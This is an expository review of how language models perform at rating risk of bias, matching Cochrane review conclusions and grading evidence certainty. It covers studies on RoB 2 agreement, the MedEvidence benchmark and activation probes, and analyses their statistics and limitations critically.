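Researchers have tested language models far more thoroughly on risk of bias. Most recent studies use RoB 2, the 2019 version of Cochrane's tool for randomised trials. The rater answers up to 22 factual questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were receiving. An algorithm uses the answers to propose a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk in each of five domains: randomisation, deviations from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. The overall rating is usually the worst of the five. The original tool, RoB 1, has no algorithm and relies more on the rater's judgement.

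In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 2 the full reports of 100 trials, along with any protocols or registry entries. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o only the methods sections of 75 trials. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials and had three experienced reviewers rate the same trials afresh. Half of the 40 ratings concerned the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and the other half concerned the effect of adhering to it.

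*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of ratings for 50 trials, each trial from a different published review. The ratings came from OpenAI's o3, a new panel of three people, and the original reviewers. The three-way kappa for the overall rating was 0.16, which counts as slight agreement.

| Raters compared | Tool | Same overall rating | Kappa |
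|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues: Claude 2 and Cochrane | RoB 2 | 41% | 0.22 |
| Rose and colleagues: GPT-4o and Cochrane | RoB 1 | 51% | 0.22 |
| Huang, Lai and colleagues: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Cochrane (effect of assignment) | RoB 2 | 57.5% | not given |
| The same, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and new reviewers | RoB 2 | 65% | not given |
| Gandhi and colleagues: o3 and original reviewers | RoB 2 | 36% | 0.14 |
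| The same, o3 and new panel | RoB 2 | 46% | 0.23 |
| The same, new panel and original reviewers | RoB 2 | 54% | 0.36 |

The figure of 0.16 reflects disagreement between the two human teams as well as o3's performance. The teams gave the same rating to only 54 percent of the trials, so o3's 46 percent agreement with the new panel is mediocre, but not far below the human teams' agreement. With only 50 trials, the confidence intervals for the two comparisons' kappas (0.23 and 0.36) overlap widely. Panel members agreed with one another more often, on 70 percent of trials, as colleagues who interpret the rules similarly tend to do.

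However, o3 was strict, rating 34 percent of the trials high risk, compared with 22 percent for the panel and 12 percent for the original reviewers. It rated seven trials high risk that the original reviewers had rated low, and the reverse never happened. Despite its strictness, it did not reliably detect high-risk trials, identifying only 5 of the 11 that the panel considered high risk. Consistent strictness also damages a GRADE rating more than scattered mistakes, which can partly cancel out across a group of trials, because a strict rater will more often conclude that high-risk trials dominate the evidence.

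### Why the results vary

Some of the variation comes from how common each rating was. Cochrane reviewers had rated 53 of the 75 trials in Rose and colleagues' study high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would have matched them 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for GPT-4o. That program's kappa would have been zero. Huang, Lai and colleagues report 70 percent accuracy for the effect of adhering to treatment, but all 20 trials assessed for that effect were at high risk overall, so always answering "high" would have scored 100 percent.

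The models also had different information. GPT-4o rated 25 of the 53 high-risk trials as low or uncertain risk, perhaps because it did not receive the results section, where investigators often report problems such as missing patients. By contrast, o3 had the whole article and could search the web, but Gandhi and colleagues told it to rely strictly on reported information and not to speculate. Human reviewers are sometimes more forgiving. Huang, Lai and colleagues found a Cochrane review that credited a trial with a safeguard its report never mentioned, on the grounds that the investigator was experienced and had probably left out the details to save words. A model that marks down such a trial may be following the instructions more literally than human reviewers do.

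Agreement was better on simple factual questions. For randomisation, GPT-4o matched Cochrane on 79 percent of trials (kappa 0.54), and o3's kappa with the new panel was 0.43. o3's kappa with the panel was 0.03 for deviations from the intended treatment, where raters have to judge whether the deviations arose from the trial itself and could have affected the result. The two human teams also agreed little on this question (kappa 0.25). *Can AI assess literature like experts?* similarly reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 agreed most closely with human raters on checklists with well-defined decision points.

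Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 83 percent of RoB 2's factual questions correctly on average. In one of its mistakes, it quoted a statement that a psychologist had generated the randomisation list with Excel's RAND function, then answered that the article gave no information about the method. Another source of error is the step from answers to judgements. When Huang, Lai and colleagues ignored the model's own judgements and ran its answers through the RoB 2 algorithm, accuracy on deviations from treatment rose from 55 to 95 percent for trials about adherence. Nearly all of those trials were high risk, so any change that produced more "high" ratings would have raised accuracy. For trials about assignment, accuracy rose only from 65 to 67.5 percent.

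Larger and more recent tests support the same idea. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote RoB 2's rules as a program and checked whether the judgements of ten models followed from the models' own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 88 percent of its domain judgements following from its answers, but it was consistent at every step in only 45 percent of assessments, compared with 30 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24 percent for GPT 5.1. Most of Gemini's inconsistent domain judgements were in one domain, deviations from the intended treatment, where its judgement followed from its answers only 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 to 99 percent in the other four.

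A judgement that departs from the algorithm's rules can still be right, because the algorithm only proposes a rating, which a reviewer may overrule. But when Huang, Tang and colleagues enforced the rules, accuracy improved by 2 to 24 percent, depending on the model. This suggests that software should use a language model to answer the factual questions and an ordinary program to apply the rules. That arrangement would not correct the model's wrong answers, and someone would still have to settle the points that the rules leave open.

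The same paper's criticism of how models use evidence is less convincing. It calls a correct rating a "blind guess" if the passage the model quotes doesn't closely match the one human experts quoted. The share of Gemini 3 Flash's answers that counted as blind guesses ranged from 3.1 percent under the loosest standard of matching to 46.5 percent under the strictest. Since a trial report can mention blinding in several places, a model may quote a different sentence from the experts and still have a good reason for its rating.

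Published results may also be too favourable. Developers usually adjust a prompt until it works, and if they do this on the test trials, the final score will be inflated. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies covering 440 tasks. For 99.8 percent of the tasks, the researchers did not report setting the test data aside before they refined the prompt. Some may have done so without reporting it. Rose and colleagues did report developing their prompt on 25 separate trials. The published Cochrane ratings may also have been in a model's training data. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by leaving the name of the tool out of their prompt.

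### Repeating a rating and getting it right

A rater is repeatable if it gives the same answer when asked again. Fixed rules, even bad ones, always give the same answer for the same inputs. Language models sometimes change their answers, although they can be nearly as repeatable on simple items. *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* had a model appraise the same reviews 60 times with a yes-or-no checklist, and the model's answers to 18 of the 27 items never changed.

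Poor repeatability limits accuracy. Suppose that a model gives each possible answer about a trial with a fixed probability. The chance that two runs agree is the sum of the squares of these probabilities. The chance that one run is right is the probability of the correct answer, whose square cannot be larger than that sum. So, on average,

accuracy ≤ √(agreement between runs)

Rose and colleagues ran GPT-4o twice on each trial, and it gave the same overall rating 74.7 percent of the time. This agreement rate limits its accuracy to at most about 86 percent, even against a perfect answer key. It doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since a program that always answers "high" would give the same rating on both runs even when that rating was wrong.

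A model's ratings can be consistent and still often differ from Cochrane's. In that experiment, GPT-4o repeated its rating for 56 of the 75 trials, but its first ratings matched Cochrane's for only 38. So for at least 18 trials, it gave the same rating twice and that rating differed from Cochrane's. Cochrane may have been wrong about some of these trials, but a third run would not show which. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues ran Claude 2 three times on each trial and took the most common answer, but those answers matched only 41 percent of Cochrane's overall ratings.

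Any system that, like *GUIDE*, calls in experts only when two agents disagree will miss errors that both agents make. It should still catch unstable ratings, which are probably wrong more often than stable ones. Developers could reduce shared errors by using two unrelated models, and could estimate how many remain by having experts check a random sample of the ratings on which the agents agree.

Repeatability is still valuable when reviewers update a review. If the same program rates the old and new evidence and the grade changes, the evidence must have changed. A company may have replaced its commercial language model in the meantime, so the reviewers would need to rate the old evidence again before comparing the two grades.

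### What a person still has to decide

Guyatt, whose Core GRADE papers set out the current essentials, is also working on an AI tool to rate certainty. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, argues that such a tool needs a person with a deep understanding of GRADE to specify and check many decisions, including:

- the four-part clinical question;
- the source of the estimate for patients' risk without the treatment;
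- the threshold and, where it applies, the minimal important difference for every outcome;
- whether an estimate is so close to no difference that reviewers should rate the claim of "little or no effect" instead;
- the statistical model for pooling the trials;
- the point at which high-risk trials dominate the evidence;
- the subgroups to examine, and which of them should show the larger effect.

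Guyatt also wants the software to justify its key decisions so that a person can check them. In Guyatt's view, even the most advanced models are still far from being able to turn evidence into recommendations, which involves considering costs, fairness and patients' preferences.

The list combines different kinds of decision. A model can search for published minimal important differences, but a person has to take responsibility for choosing one, because the choice reflects values. The choice of statistical model is more technical, and a good language model might already make it as well as many reviewers do, though Guyatt offers no experiment that tests this. A team has to make most of the decisions on the list only once per review or once per outcome, ideally before anyone sees the results. It could make them in an afternoon and have software apply them to dozens of trials, so the list still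 allows a great deal of automation.

The best argument for further automation is that human reviewing is slow. In Huang, Lai and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9 minutes to assess a trial, and the reviewers took 31.5. Bobrovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models*, report that their system, otto-SR, reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they estimate would otherwise have taken about 12 work-years. Otto-SR found 96.7 percent of the relevant studies during screening, compared with 81.7 percent for pairs of human reviewers, and extracted data with 93.1 percent accuracy, compared with 79.7 percent.

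These results concern finding studies and copying facts, where there is usually a right answer, so they do not show that software can rate certainty. They still matter because ratings depend on having all the trials and the correct numbers. Slow updates are also a problem. Cochrane's high rating for vitamin D and asthma stood for seven years before the update withdrew the claim of benefit. A rougher rating that included the newer trials might have served patients better during some of that time.

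Wide use of one program as strict as o3 would also shift ratings across all of medicine in the same direction, whereas an overly strict human team affects only its own reviews. Reviewers could detect this shift only if some of them kept rating evidence independently. Slides published by the National Academies describe a plan to compare human-only, semi-automated and fully automated methods on individual tasks within ongoing Cochrane updates. Because the updates are new, the models could not have seen the reviewers' answers in training.

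## Whether models discount weak studies

A careful reviewer trusts a trial less if it lost many patients to follow-up or recorded few events, and may decline to draw a conclusion from it. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested whether language models do the same. In their benchmark, MedEvidence, a model reads the studies behind a Cochrane conclusion and has to reach the same conclusion, but does not have to give a GRADE rating.

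### How the questions were built

Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model chooses from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion. "Insufficient data" means that no study had enough data for them to analyse.

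Three annotators with one to five years of graduate education wrote the questions from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and April 2024. They used only reviews that included 12 or fewer studies, all with abstracts in PubMed. They identified the studies behind each conclusion and kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75 percent of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. This left 284 questions from 100 reviews, based on 329 articles. Models received the full text of the 114 articles that were freely available and the abstracts of the rest.

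The MedEvidence annotators recorded the reviewers' "may reduce" as "lower", the same answer as for "reduces", and discarded conclusions in which the reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it. A model can therefore score well without distinguishing high certainty from low. MedEvidence tests for doubt only where the reviewers declined to state the direction of the effect.

### What the models got right and wrong

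Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, scored highest at 62.4 percent (confidence interval 56.4 to 68.5), followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4 percent. "No difference" is the right answer to about a third of the questions, so always giving that answer would score about 33 percent. DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4 percent when it had to answer from memory, which suggests that its higher score came from reading the studies.

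Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose that answer, and often confused it with "no difference". Their accuracy rose steadily with the certainty rating that the reviewers had given the evidence.

These two results overlap. Most "uncertain effect" questions concern evidence that reviewers rated poorly, so a model that avoids that answer will do worse on weak evidence even if it otherwise handles weak studies well. The right answer to 81 of the 284 questions is either "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", so a model that never chose either could score at most 71 percent.

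### The school testing question

One question concerned schoolchildren and staff who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19. Was their infection rate higher, lower or the same if they took daily tests and kept attending school, compared with isolating for ten days? The models' only source was the full text of a single trial.

The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because of risk of bias and imprecision, two of GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty. Only 76 percent of the schools that used isolation and 83 percent of those that used daily testing had test results available for staff. The confidence interval was also wide and included the possibility of no effect.

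Every model got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a rate ratio of 0.96 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. That interval means daily testing could have done anything from reducing infections by 25% to increasing them by 22%. The model did not mention the missing results. It also used figures for symptomatic infections only, although the question asked about all infections.

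A second question shows why "uncertain effect" is hard to predict. Three trials had tested whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than drug treatment does. None found a significant difference in its main analysis (P = 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08), although the third found a benefit when the investigators analysed patients by the treatment they actually received. DeepSeek V3 called the evidence mixed and answered "uncertain effect". The answer key had "no difference", because the annotators used that label whenever reviewers wrote that there was "no significant difference".

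By the standard of the answer key, DeepSeek V3 was too sure on one question and too doubtful on the other. But reviewers, like the readers of the Naranex abstract, can mistake a non-significant result for proof of no difference. The answer marked correct in MedEvidence therefore depends partly on how the review team phrased such results, which a model cannot learn from the trials.

### Instructions and worked examples

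Models might do better if told how to weigh evidence. Polzak and colleagues therefore wrote an expert-guided prompt that asked the model to act as a Cochrane review author. The model first summarised each article, noting its design, population and level of evidence, on a scale from systematic reviews of trials down to expert opinion. It then answered the question from the summaries.

The prompt helped the five weakest models but hurt several of the strongest. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 percent. Models still did worse when the evidence was less certain.

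This is a limited test of whether instructions can make a model more sceptical. The scale ranks studies mainly by design, so it would place most randomised trials close together. It mentions narrow confidence intervals and low-quality trials, but gives no guidance on missing data or small numbers of events. The two-step procedure may also have made the results worse, because the model answered from its summary and couldn't take into account any weakness it had left out.

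Worked examples, in which the prompt includes sample questions with their answers, had more varied effects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No examples | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.8 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.2 | 55.5 | 57.1 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.4 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek R1's output | 58.0 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
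| DeepSeek V3 | 62.4 | 56.7 | 55.5 | 57.5 |

Llama 4 Maverick gained the most, probably because the examples taught it the answer format. Without them, more than 40 percent of its answers did not match any of the five options exactly. Llama 3.3 70B always used the right format, so its gain of almost nine points must have another cause. It may have learned from the examples how the annotators used the five labels. DeepSeek V3 got worse with any number of examples, though its losses of five to seven points are close to what chance could produce.

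### Three clinicians on the same task

For a human comparison, Polzak and colleagues recruited three clinicians with an average of four years' experience. Each answered 20 randomly chosen questions from the same material as the models, taking about ten minutes per question. They averaged 71.7 percent, with scores from 65 to 75 percent. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was 0.43, about the same as experienced reviewers reached when grading the bronchiolitis evidence.

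The clinicians' average is nine points above DeepSeek V3's score, but it is based on 60 answers, 43 of them right. Even if those answers were independent, the confidence interval would run from about 59 to 82 percent, which includes the model's 62.4. The clinicians also missed more than a quarter of the answers, so a score near 100 percent is unrealistic for anyone working from the same material at the same speed.

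Another comparison favours the clinicians more clearly. Every model missed the same 53 questions, nearly one in five. A random set of 20 should contain about four of these, and the chance that it contains none is less than 2 percent. For each question in the clinicians' set, at least one clinician answered correctly. Luck may have helped, since three people guessing among five options would produce at least one right answer to a question about half the time. Still, the clinicians probably solved some problems that every model missed.

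### Do the models lack scepticism?

Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models, unlike human experts, lack scientific scepticism towards low-quality findings. Part of their evidence is how accuracy varied with what they call source concordance, the share of a question's studies that individually point to the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92 percent of the time when all the studies pointed to that answer and 41 percent of the time when none did.

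Even a sceptical reader could show a drop of this kind, because a question is harder for anyone when every study on its own suggests the wrong answer. The clinicians might have shown the same pattern, but Polzak and colleagues do not report the clinicians' scores by concordance.

Some of these questions require arithmetic, not doubt. One asked whether more people survive cardiac arrest if untrained bystanders give chest compressions without stopping for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference, but the pooled relative risk was 1.21, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.46, so the right answer was "higher". To see how this can happen, suppose that the three trials were equally large and all found a relative risk of 1.21. The standard error of the pooled logarithm is

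(ln 1.46 − ln 1.01) / 3.92 = 0.094

and each trial's standard error would be √3 times as large, or 0.163. Each trial alone would then have an interval from 0.88 to 1.66, which includes 1. A model that reads the trials one at a time and counts significant results will answer "no difference". It needs to pool the data, and being more sceptical of the trials would not help.

A more serious problem is that DeepSeek V3 produced the concordance labels. It answered each question from one study at a time, and a study counted as agreeing if that answer matched the review's. For a question with only one study, the label therefore records little more than whether DeepSeek V3 got the question right, so the link between concordance and the model's accuracy comes partly from how the labels were made. When two of the clinicians each answered 50 questions, using one study per question, they agreed with the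 model's labels only 74 percent of the time.

Formatting errors also distort comparisons between models. Eight of the 25 models gave a valid answer to fewer than 60 percent of the questions, and one of them, OpenBioLLM 8B, never gave one. All four medically trained models were among the eight, so the finding that medical training does not help, or does harm, may reflect how well models follow instructions more than how well they judge evidence. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, a medical model, scored 60 percent on questions whose sources were all abstracts, the same as Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3 percent on questions whose sources were all full articles. Even DeepSeek V3 lost credit on one question after reaching the right conclusion, apparently because it had put asterisks around the word "Lower". But formatting does not explain most of the errors, since only about 58 percent of valid answers were correct.

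Questions based on a single study provide better evidence for the claim because they need no pooling. No model reached 60 percent on these. One concerned a trial of methylphenidate, a stimulant, for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. The trial's abstract reports that fatigue fell significantly with the drug but not with placebo. This compares each group with its own starting point, a common form of spin. The reviewers compared the groups with each other and found no difference. Every model got the question wrong. On another question, DeepSeek R1 concluded from a 12-patient trial that doxepin reduces fatigue, but the reviewers considered the trial too small to support any conclusion.

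Models do sometimes notice such weaknesses. In a trial of 87 premature infants, only two developed a serious bowel disease, both in the same group. DeepSeek V3 pointed out the small sample and the few cases, and was the only model to correctly answer "uncertain effect". A fair reading of MedEvidence is that the models of 2025 often took a study's result at face value, but that the 92 and 41 percent figures are poor evidence of this.

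### False evidence

Two other teams altered the evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took the 203 MedEvidence questions with definite answers. They replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a poison. In an altered report, for example, heroin or a SIM card might have improved patients' health in a randomised trial.

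The nine models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly gave the same answers for the altered treatments as for the real ones. Without the trial reports, they were more likely to answer "uncertain", so they could partly detect that the treatments were implausible. Telling them to be sceptical raised the rate of "uncertain" answers only slightly more for the altered treatments than for the real ones. The average difference was less than 13 percentage points for every model. One model reasoned that "SIM card" might mean a flat, absorbable material.

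*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) had seven models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, and a panel of other models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.90 from memory and 3.16 with the abstracts of the original studies. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in those abstracts, it scored 1.01, and the other six models also fell to about 1. Gemini therefore abandoned conclusions that it could partly reach from memory.

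Models are often right to follow the evidence they are given. MedEvidence itself tests whether a model can reach a review's conclusion from the studies it receives, and a good reviewer wouldn't ignore trials that contradicted their own beliefs. They would report what the trials found and add that something was badly wrong, which these models seldom did. Neither experiment made the trials weaker, though. A more direct test of whether models discount weak studies would keep a trial's result the same, increase the number of dropouts or reduce the number of events, and check whether the model's conclusion became more cautious.

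### Results from newer models

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 67.8 percent of questions drawn from systematic reviews, but rated the quality of the evidence correctly only 38.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o mini, an older and much smaller model, did only modestly worse, scoring 60.3 and 32.1 percent.

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, set a harder task. Agents had to search the web and write a full conclusion, while software blocked access to the Cochrane review that contained the answer. The researchers split each conclusion into single facts. They then calculated F1 from the share of the agent's facts that the review supported, with a penalty for contradictions, and the share of the review's facts that the agent covered. On 268 recent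 reviews, the best of the original eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 model, later scored 0.411.

These scores are not comparable with MedEvidence's percentages. An agent loses credit for a true statement that does not appear in the review, and no human experts attempted the task. In 18 of the 20 agent logs that the team examined, the agent combined the evidence incorrectly, for example by overstating findings that reviewers had called "very uncertain" or by inventing effect sizes.

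The newest models have also shown the opposite fault, in biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to 16 experimental results, one at a time, and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. Both models ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance, but their probabilities were too low overall. This may be less of a fault than it seems, because half the hypotheses in the test were true by design, and a lower starting estimate may be sensible in ordinary research. Telling the models that half were true helped only modestly.

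The researchers also measured how far each result moved a model's estimate, using the weight of evidence:

w = log[pₖ / (1 − pₖ)] − log[pₖ₋₁ / (1 − pₖ₋₁)]

Here pₖ is the model's probability after k results. A move from 50 to 80 percent, for example, multiplies the odds by four. If the model weighs evidence correctly, hypotheses that receive such a boost should turn out to be true at four times the odds of similar hypotheses that receive none. The actual difference was smaller, so the models overreacted to single results. They moved in the right direction on average, and only slightly after inconclusive results. But they discounted too little for what GRADE calls indirectness, giving too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across all genes when the question was about one gene.

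## The grade a model states and the signal inside it

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can examine the numbers it computes before it answers. If those numbers separated well-supported claims from poorly supported ones, developers could use them to flag weak claims even when the model's stated grades were useless. Tayebi Arasteh tested this idea in June 2026 on the 22 models from an earlier section whose stated grades were less accurate than guessing.

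### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts them using the surrounding text. The numbers at a given layer are called activations, and large models use several thousand per token.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To predict whether a medical statement is true, for example, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

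p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b to fit examples with known answers, without changing the language model, and then test the probe on new examples.

Researchers often measure how well a score separates true statements from false ones by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, or 50 and 100 as percentages.

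Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise correct answers to 500 US medical examination questions. The average AUROC across four small open-weight models was 0.775. The AUROC fell by about 0.10 when they reworded the questions as patients' messages, clinical notes or slang, and by 0.03 when they tested the probes on medical specialties left out of training. It fell by 0.21, to little better than chance, on questions from Indian entrance examinations. Rewriting 100 of the Indian questions in the American style made no difference, so the researchers suspect that this drop comes from how the examiners wrote the wrong answers.

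A successful probe shows that activations contain information that correlates with the labels in a particular dataset. It does not show that the model uses this information, or that the information is what the researchers meant to detect. Activations also encode a text's length, topic and vocabulary, so if most of the true statements in a dataset were long, a probe could score well by detecting length.

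### The probe and the stated grades

Tayebi Arasteh gave each model the text of a clinical claim and recorded the activations at its last token. The study used 14,425 of the 20,611 graded claims to train the probes, 3,093 to choose the best layer in each model, and the remaining 3,093 for testing. In a separate prompt, each model had to rate the evidence behind each claim as high, moderate, low or very low.

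The median probe graded 47.0 percent of the test claims correctly, compared with 22.2 percent for the models' stated grades. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt did not improve the stated grades, which were correct for 21.8 percent of claims. Without examples, six models gave no usable grades because they either ignored the format or gave nearly every claim the same grade, so Tayebi Arasteh left them out of that comparison.

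Accuracy is a poor measure here, so the gap of 25 points is less decisive than it looks. "Low" was the right answer for 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims, so a program that always answered "low" would score 48.5 percent, slightly more than the probe. The probe's training labels reflected how common each grade was, while the models had no such information. Without examples, the models beat the probe only on claims whose correct grade was "moderate", which suggests that they chose "moderate" too often. Always answering "moderate" would score 24.6 percent, so overusing that grade could account for most of the result.

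A fairer comparison asks whether stronger claims received higher grades. Tayebi Arasteh turned the probe's four probabilities into an average grade,

s = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄

where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of the four grades in order. The rank correlation between this score and the correct grade, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for no relationship, had a median of 0.34. For the stated grades it was −0.03, or 0.08 with examples. By this measure the probes did detect something, though weakly, and the stated grades carried almost no information about the labels.

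Even this comparison favours the probe, which learned from thousands of labelled claims, while the models saw at most eight. The probe also produced a finely graded score, while the models gave only one of four answers. Mishra and colleagues made a more even comparison for truth by asking each model whether an answer was correct and measuring the probability it gave to "Yes". For the two larger models, this worked about as well as the probe. Tayebi Arasteh recorded only the grade each model chose, so the models' probabilities for the four grades may have contained more information than the grades.

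### What the controls show

Tayebi Arasteh first checked whether the probes had succeeded by chance. Probes trained on shuffled grades had a median AUROC of 44.8, compared with 71.8 for those trained on the real grades. The activations therefore contain information related to the grades.

Tayebi Arasteh next tested whether the wording of the claims could explain this, by training an ordinary text classifier on the words and letter sequences in each claim, with more weight on the rarer ones. The classifier reached an AUROC of 78.9 and beat the probe in every model. Controlling for the classifier's score reduced the correlation between the probe's score and the correct grade to 0.11, and it was not statistically significant in any model. The probes scored 11.3 points higher than a classifier that used only length, cautious words and word frequency, so they had picked up more than those features.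 But the results do not establish that the models represent strength of evidence, because the classifier trained on words and letter sequences did better than the probes.

This control is less convincing where Tayebi Arasteh added the text classifier's score to the activations. The combined classifier did 5.6 points worse than the text classifier alone. It could have matched the text classifier by ignoring the activations, so it had probably overfitted to accidental patterns among thousands of activations. The result therefore does not prove that activations have nothing to add. Overfitting might also explain why the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the best probe, since smaller models have fewer activations per token. Tayebi Arasteh suggests instead that small models stay closer to the surface of the text.

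The most useful test would compare claims with nearly the same wording but different grades, because word counts wouldn't help tell those grades apart. Tayebi Arasteh planned such a test, but the collection contained almost no pairs of this kind.

A third control tested whether the signal carried over from one grading system to another. Probes trained on claims from two of the three systems had a median AUROC of 52.0 on claims from the third, no better than probes trained on shuffled grades. Across medical topics, performance ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. It was highest where all the claims on a topic came from one source, so the probe needed only to recognise the source. A hospital could not train such a probe on one set of claims and rely on it for another. The failure is weaker evidence that models lack any general signal, because the three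 systems grade different things.

Tayebi Arasteh then tested whether the probe was detecting truth rather than grade. In the full collection, the weights that predicted grade also predicted truth, with an AUROC of 84.2. In a smaller set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, the AUROC fell to 50.4, which is about chance. This is evidence that the probe does not simply detect truth.

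However, the smaller set was flawed because its low-grade claims were almost all one-sentence trial findings written to a template, while its high-grade claims were reversed practices and official recommendations. A probe could tell the two grades apart almost perfectly (99.9), presumably by recognising the type of text. The experiment may therefore show only that a claim's source is separate from its truth.

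Tayebi Arasteh also reports that the directions for grade and truth were at right angles. The angle adds little evidence, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 activations typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which is an angle of about 89 degrees. In the full collection the angle was 89.3 degrees, even though grade predicted truth well there.

The last control was steering, in which researchers change a model's activations while it writes and observe the effect on its answers. Tayebi Arasteh used the formula

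h′ = h + α·m·w

where w is the direction for grade, scaled to length 1, m is the average size of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength of the push. If the models used this direction to express certainty, pushing along it should have changed their stated certainty more than pushing in a random direction. In six models it did not (P = 0.39), and the grade direction had the larger effect in only three. This gives no reason to think that the signal influences what models express. With six models and one kind of intervention, it cannot rule that out, and a direction that mostly reflects vocabulary would be an unlikely control for certainty anyway.

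Tayebi Arasteh still proposes using the probe to flag claims with low or very low grades for human review. The median flag had an AUROC of 69.2 and was right 70.6 percent of the time, but 72.9 percent of the test claims had those grades, so flagging everything would have been right slightly more often. The ranking could help a reviewer who has time to check only some claims. A text classifier would do about as well and would also work for models whose activations are not public.

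### Where the grades came from

The word "grade" suggests a judgement like GRADE's, but most of the labels had a very different origin.

| Source | Graded claims | What the source assessed | How Tayebi Arasteh converted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trials | 19,870 | A program's estimate of one trial's risk of bias | Best quarter moderate, middle half low, worst quarter very low |
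| Medical reversals | 395 | Established practices that a trial contradicted | High, as the apparent grade before the reversal |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | Public health programmes | Strong evidence high, sufficient or unstated moderate, insufficient low |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | Screening and other preventive care | A high, B moderate, C low, D and I very low |

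Trialstreamer supplied 96 percent of the graded claims, each a finding from a single trial. Their labels reflect only risk of bias, one of GRADE's five reasons for rating down evidence, and measure it only relative to the other trials in the collection. Even if every trial had been excellent, a quarter of the claims would have been labelled very low, and none could have been labelled high.

The risk-of-bias estimates also help explain why word counts beat the probe. Marshall, Nye and colleagues (2020), in *Trialstreamer*, describe the program that produces these estimates as a logistic regression on the words and short phrases in a trial's title and abstract. The claims in Tayebi Arasteh's study are passages that the Trialstreamer database extracts from those abstracts. The text classifier was therefore predicting the output of another word-counting program from part of the same text, which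 gave it an advantage over the probe of the model's activations.

The estimates are useful for their original purpose of putting better trials first in search results. Their AUROC against Cochrane reviewers' judgements was 0.80. They were poor as yes-or-no judgements. Only 44 percent of the trials that the program called low risk were low risk according to Cochrane, and the program found only 46 percent of the trials that Cochrane considered low risk. A model that judged risk of bias perfectly would still disagree with many of the program's labels.

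The models could not have judged the trials, because they saw only the claim. One example, lightly edited in the paper, is that polished surfaces showed "insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces", which is labelled "very low". The claim does not include how the investigators assigned the samples, how many there were or whether other trials had similar results. A GRADE expert would refuse to rate it, but the prompt offered only the four grades, and Tayebi Arasteh counted an answer without one as an error. No human raters attempted the task, so it is unclear what score would be good.
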